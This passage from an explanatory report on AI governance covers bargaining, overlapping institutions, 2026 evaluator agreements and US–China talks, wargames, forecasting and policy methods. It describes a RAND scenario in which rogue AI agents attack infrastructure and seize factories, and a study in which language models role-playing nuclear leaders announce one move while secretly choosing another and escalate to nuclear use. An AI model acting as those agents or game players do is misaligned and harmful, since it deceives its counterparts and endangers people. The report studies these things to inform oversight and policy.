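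For example, suppose noise from a data centre costs each of 1,000 neighbours $50 a year, and quieter cooling would cost the owner $30,000 a year. The neighbours would gain $50,000 from it, so a deal is possible. If negotiating costs $40 per neighbour, the total cost is $70,000, more than the neighbours would gain, so there is no deal. If agents cut that to $1, the total is $31,000 and the deal goes ahead.

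Easy bargaining doesn't solve every problem. If all 1,000 neighbours have to agree, any of them can hold out for more money, and each may exaggerate how much the noise bothers them. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when only the buyer knows what the item is worth to the buyer, only the seller knows what it is worth to the seller, and either value could be higher, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Faster agents would face the same limit unless they could credibly reveal what their owners wanted. People with few rights or little money would also have little to bargain with, and agents that negotiate easily could collude against outsiders.

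Bargaining also relies on someone to enforce the result. A court can make a data centre pay its neighbours, but it can't reliably make a nuclear power keep a promise. Nor can the prospect of paying compensation deter a catastrophe that would leave nobody to collect it. AI negotiators might still help states find deals that human diplomats would miss, such as access to chips in return for inspections, but the states would need some other way to make those deals last.

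### Overlapping institutions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that kept shared resources going without a private owner or a central ruler. In the Turkish fishing town of Alanya, one of the cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990), fishers listed the good fishing spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. Cheats were easy to catch because the fisher whose turn it was would find them there.

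Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, rules that the users helped to write, monitors who answered to the users, light penalties for a first offence and cheap ways to settle disputes. Larger systems had layers, with local groups inside regional ones. She used the word *polycentric* for governance by many centres that make decisions independently but take account of one another.

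Repeated games help to explain why such features work. Suppose cheating is always noticed at once, but each round also carries a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If punishment is permanent, cooperation lasts only 20 rounds on average. If punishment lasts two rounds, the players spend about 9 per cent of their time in it. Suppose also that each round pays 5 for cheating on a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each during punishment. The two-round punishment then still deters cheating if players value the next round's payoff at least about 0.67 times as much as the current one's, compared with 0.53 for permanent punishment.

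Several monitors can also do better than one. With the same payoffs, permanent punishment and no false alarms, cooperation requires d to be at least 1/(1 + m), where m is the chance in each round that the others notice a cheat. One monitor with a 50 per cent chance of noticing gives a threshold of 0.67. With three such monitors working independently, the chance that at least one notices is 88 per cent, which lowers the threshold to 0.53. For AI, the three might be a national testing institute, an insurer and an auditor. The benefit disappears if they all rely on the same company's data, or if each assumes that another is checking.

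The communities Ostrom studied were mostly small and stable, and they could survive a few cheats. AI developers can hide what they are doing more easily than fishers can, and some violations may cause irreversible harm. Companies might also move to whichever jurisdiction has the weakest rules. Overlapping institutions are therefore best suited to frequent, repairable harms, such as fraud by AI agents or careless releases.

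Cooperation also needs some protection from the rivalry between states. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that humanity needs both an ecosystem in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful influence, and a global security architecture that keeps competitors stable enough to build that ecosystem. A state that fears defeat next year gives little weight to the later benefits of cooperating, which supports working on security first. But Predd and colleagues call the two "interdependent", so they are not arguing that one must be finished before the other begins. Inspectors and trusted auditors, for instance, would be useful to both.

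The report claims that the United States and China both want to avoid losing the ability to determine their own course. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the report at Fudan University in Shanghai, singles this out as a limited but meaningful basis for cooperation. One Chinese research centre's interest is only slight evidence about Beijing's policy, but the shared aim is modest enough to be plausible.

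### What companies and governments had agreed by December 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Of these, companies have done the most to put outside evaluators into practice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators need to be there early. The Hugging Face attack happened during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

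In October Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

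OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Both companies choose their own evaluators. Unlike Ostrom's monitors, who answer to the users of a shared resource, an evaluator who expects to be replaced after a critical report has a reason to be lenient.

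A wider agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The law firm notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't seem to cover the rest of the industry.

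The signatories met officials again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committees by then too. So in early December the accord was still mostly a timetable. A missed date would be easier to detect than a weak audit.

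The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Brazilian magazine Veja reported that day that the details of the incident channel had yet to be settled.

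In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says both leaders agreed at that meeting that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This was the meeting's most specific promise. He mentioned other safeguards but described no way to check compliance. Neither side can easily see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation, so k could be very large. In the same week, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad.

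| Arrangement | State in early December 2026 | Who can check it | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic | METR at work inside the company | METR, within limits on access | Public criticism |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Four agreements signed for a first phase | The assessors, within the scope of their projects | Public criticism |
| White House accord | First deadlines at the end of December | Auditors that the companies hire | Embarrassment, and perhaps pressure from officials |
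| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September, with details still open in mid-November | Each side's own intelligence | Loss of trust |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Announced by Bessent in November | No method announced | Unclear |

None of these arrangements limits how capable AI may become, so they don't yet test whether rivals would give up a real advantage. The incident channel may be the best place for the two governments to start building a track record. Each could compare the other's reports with what its own intelligence services find, and a false or missing report would do far less harm than a broken promise about weapons. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

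## Games, forecasts and simulations used to weigh the outcomes

No world with many advanced AI systems has existed yet, so there is no record of how often one ends in cooperation or collapse. Researchers instead put officials through invented crises, survey experts, and have language models play the leaders of rival states. Like scenario matrices and formal race models, these methods are better for identifying what an outcome depends on than for estimating how likely it is.

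### Role-played crises

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what the president should do. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise again. Note-takers record which questions the advice depended on and which tools and plans the players wished they had.

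RAND ran a scenario called *Robot Insurgency* four times in 2025. About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts, and the rest were current or former officials. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking control of factories.

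The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could turn a shared emergency into a war. Players also listed "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

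The exercise provides no evidence that such an attack is likely, because RAND's designers decided in advance that rogue agents were behind it. They also wrote the second turn before anyone played the first, so the players could not find out whether their advice would have worked.

With only four runs, some of the agreement between them could also be chance. In all four, players wanted to shut down infected machines and doubted that the government could do it. If only half of all such groups would raise a particular point, all four would still raise it about 6 per cent of the time. Among 30 such points, about two would appear in every run by chance.

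*Two Moonshots*, an exercise RAND ran six times, bears more directly on whether rivals would race or cooperate. Players hear that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claims to have built it and wants government help. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or slowing down China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. The exercise suggests that the choice depends heavily on whether officials expect the first AGI to bring a lasting lead, though it can't show which group was right about AI. RAND could test the effect of that expectation directly by telling a randomly chosen half of the groups that a lead would last and the other half that it would not.

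The largest of these series, *Viral Uplift*, had ten exercises and 119 participants. In its scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups try to get similar weapons. According to RAND, participants had to judge whether to restrict AI models or focus on dangerous people and states. Their highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases, which would help with either approach.

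Players have more influence over the story in Intelligence Rising, an older tabletop game in which teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. That makes it more relevant to a distributed world than a fixed story is. People who had run 43 of these games reported that races tended to be destabilising, and that teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. But someone has to decide whether an act of sabotage succeeds or how quickly a laboratory advances, so the results partly reflect the views of whoever designs and runs the game.

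Girven, who works on the RAND exercises, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations so far, but even if 70 per cent of groups avoided war, a real crisis would not necessarily have a 70 per cent chance of ending peacefully.

### Asking experts

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2023) reports an early survey in which experts in government and industry rated how likely various AI developments were and how much impact they would have. Respondents were fairly confident that AI would involve many interacting agents and less certain about a single powerful one. They were therefore predicting that AI would be distributed, but not that it would be stable. The survey predates almost all the systems discussed in this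 report, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts repeatedly, so changes in their views can be tracked. It also surveys "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Combining the experts' answers gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

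Forecasts like these can eventually be scored. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it 80 per cent scores 0.04 and someone who gave it 20 per cent scores 0.64. Over many short-term questions, these scores show whose forecasts deserve more weight. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

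Even a perfect forecast of when AGI arrives would not cover what happens afterwards. A panel of forecasters could help with that by estimating how likely one event is if another happens. For example, they might estimate the chance of a cyberattack that cuts power to a million people within a year of an open model reaching a certain level of hacking ability, and the chance of such an attack if no open model reaches that level. The difference would be an estimate of how much open access adds to the risk, although a world with such a model would probably differ in other ways too.

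A large panel may also contain much less independent judgement than its size suggests. AI experts read the same papers, often know one another, and may share assumptions about how quickly defences or institutions can adapt. If the errors of each pair of experts have a correlation of 0.3, the average view of 100 experts is only as reliable as that of about three independent experts, by the formula used earlier for groups of AI agents. Adding another hundred AI researchers would hardly change this, but people who have run hospitals, power grids or arms inspections might add more, because their mistakes are likely to differ from the researchers' mistakes.

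### Crises played by language models

Language models can play far more games than officials have time for. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

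In each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, announces what it intends to do, and secretly chooses what it will actually do, which can be different. Both sides move at the same time, choosing from 30 options that run from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Any nuclear move has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that makes it one to three steps more extreme, and only the side responsible knows that it was an accident. Over ten nuclear moves, the chance of at least one accident is between 40 and 80 per cent.

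At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception, a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, never went beyond nuclear posturing. In 16 games a model threatened a strategic strike on its rival. Three times a model's move became all-out nuclear war, though two of these were accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 beyond what it had chosen. No model ever picked any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

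The rules explain at least part of this result. Whichever side escalates further in a turn gains territory, and a side that gains enough wins. The rules treat all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides choose it in the same turn, so a state could launch alone and win, whereas in reality the other side would probably fire back. In some scenarios, the models were also told that their opportunity might not come again. The 20 games out of 21 are therefore weak evidence of how often real crises would turn nuclear, even if AI systems were making the decisions.

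Comparisons between games are more informative, because the rules stay the same. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic threats in a 16-turn game, while a game between two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed calm for 40 turns. If AI is widely distributed, states might take advice from different companies' models, and the same incident could end very differently depending on which models were involved.

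GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, mostly because it held back while its opponents escalated. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. If deadlines made no difference, a split this lopsided in that direction would occur about 3 per cent of the time. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The results still suggest that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained under time pressure.

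Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. His games also had only two sides, and newer models may behave differently, as with the small societies of AI agents described earlier. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The next useful step would be to replay the same crises with rules that make nuclear war ruinous for both sides and see whether the models start to make concessions.

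### Whether a scenario can be graded

A story about the future can be tested if it contains dates and numbers. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes month by month how automated research might lead to superintelligence. In early 2026 the group compared the parts about 2025 with what had happened. One way to measure the pace of progress is to compare the time real systems took to reach a given level, such as a test score, with the time this takes in the story. By the group's very rough estimate, the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace continued, an event that the story places two years after publication would take about three.

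This is a better record than most scenarios have, because most contain nothing precise enough to check. But the group graded its own work, and the grade mainly covers how quickly AI improved. *AI 2027* also covers whether people stay in control and how governments react, and it could be right about every test score and wrong about both. Grades for the outcomes that matter most in this report may never come in time to be useful. For example, a forecast that a distributed world will remain stable for a century can fail early, but it can't be confirmed until the century is over.

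The details that make a scenario easy to grade also tend to make it seem more likely than it is. If a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has an 11 per cent chance. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and then break off relations with the United States. Another group judged the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, even though the second event includes the first and so must be at least as likely. A story about 26 deaths in Los Angeles may hold officials' attention for two hours, but it may also lead them to prepare for that attack instead of a duller and more probable one.

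Forecasters normally guard against this by starting from a *base rate*, which is how often similar things have happened before. For distributed AI, the base rate depends on what counts as similar. Naam's comparison with the printing press suggests a difficult transition but no collapse. A comparison with nuclear weapons is more worrying. Payne points out that there have been only about 80 years of experience with them, and no great power has used one in a crisis with another. Even if the risk of such use had been 3.7 per cent a year, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of getting through those 80 years without it.

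### Choosing a policy without knowing the odds

Governments have to choose policies even if nobody can give them reliable odds. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa where about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry considered five futures for 2030. The workshop deliberately set aside how likely each future was. The futures differed in how capable AI was, how well people could control it, and how many developers were at the frontier.

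The workshop's results show that a policy can suit one future and cause trouble in another. Promoting the use of AI makes sense if progress stalls. If AI becomes much more capable but falls short of AGI, using it everywhere could gradually push people out of decisions. International cooperation was the suggested response in three of the five futures, the ones with superintelligence. It may be a less safe choice than that count suggests, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose futures to draw attention to neglected dangers, and a different five could have made cooperation seem less important.

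*Robust decision-making*, a method RAND researchers developed for long-term planning, deals with this by using far more futures. Analysts take a few policies and a model with several uncertain inputs, and run each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of input values. They then look for conditions the failures have in common, change the policy to cope with those conditions, and run it again.

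In this small example with invented figures, one policy gives a million people access to a dangerous capability and the other restricts it to 100,000. Under both, one holder in a million attempts a catastrophe each year. The uncertain inputs are the share of attempts that would work if nobody stopped them and the share of those that the world's defences would contain. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, first with spread access and then with restricted access.

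| Working attacks that defences contain | 1 attempt in 100 works | 1 attempt in 20 works | 1 attempt in 4 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10%, 1% | 39%, 5% | 92%, 22% |
| 99% | 1%, 0.1% | 5%, 0.5% | 22%, 2.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.1%, 0.01% | 0.5%, 0.05% | 2.5%, 0.25% |

Suppose a policy fails if this chance is above 15 per cent. Both policies then succeed in six of the nine futures, both fail in one, and only restriction succeeds in the other two. Spreading access fails whenever more than about one attempt in 600 gets past everything, whatever the reason, so a government would want to measure that rate. The analyst chose which futures to include, so six out of nine is not a probability.

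This table leaves out what people lose when they can't use the technology. To include that, analysts can compare policies by their *regret*, which is how much worse a policy does in a given world than the best available policy for that world. They then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The next table uses invented scores from 0 to 100 for how well things turn out overall in two worlds, one where technology favours attack and one where it favours defence.

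| Policy | Score if attack is favoured | Score if defence is favoured | Regret if attack is favoured | Regret if defence is favoured | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | 60 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Spread access | 30 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

With these scores the government should spread access, because its largest possible regret from doing so is 30 points, compared with 40 from restricting access. If spreading access would be more harmful than expected in a world that favours attack, and its score there were 10 instead of 30, the largest regret from spreading access would rise to 50 and restriction would be the better choice. The choice changes when that score falls below 20. Two people who agree about the other three scores can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the bad case would be somewhat worse.

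In a table like this one, the method gives the same answer as assuming that the two worlds are equally likely, even though it doesn't state any probabilities. With the original scores, someone who thought the chance of a world that favours attack was above 57 per cent would do better on average by restricting access. Looking only at the largest regret ignores any real evidence about the odds.

Realistic scores would also be hard to find. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimated what the economy would lose by giving up autonomous AI until 2045, a stricter policy than limiting who may use it. To be worthwhile, the policy would have to bring other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times existing annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. The highest estimate of the cost is more than double the lowest, and a realistic score would also need an estimate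 of the harm that restriction might prevent.

Catastrophes that nobody can recover from are even harder to score. Barnett and Scher, who fear extinction, would enter an enormous loss for spreading access, while Naam, who fears tyranny, would enter one for restricting it. If either loss is a million points, it outweighs every other figure, and the result depends only on what the person filling in the table already believed.

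The method is more useful for improving policies than for choosing between two extremes. Suppose a third policy, staged access for defenders, scores 50 if attack is favoured and 75 if defence is. Its largest regret is 15, lower than that of either other policy. But if the models leaked early and its score when attack is favoured fell to 25, its largest regret would be 35, and spreading access would again be the better choice. The government would therefore need to find out how well it could protect the models before relying on staged access.

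This method could also test the AGI Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller. The preparations they recommend would help in many of the futures considered here, including some where AGI never arrives. The strategy would face its hardest test if AI software alone improved so fast that one developer gained a huge lead within months, because new power supplies and air defences can take years to build.
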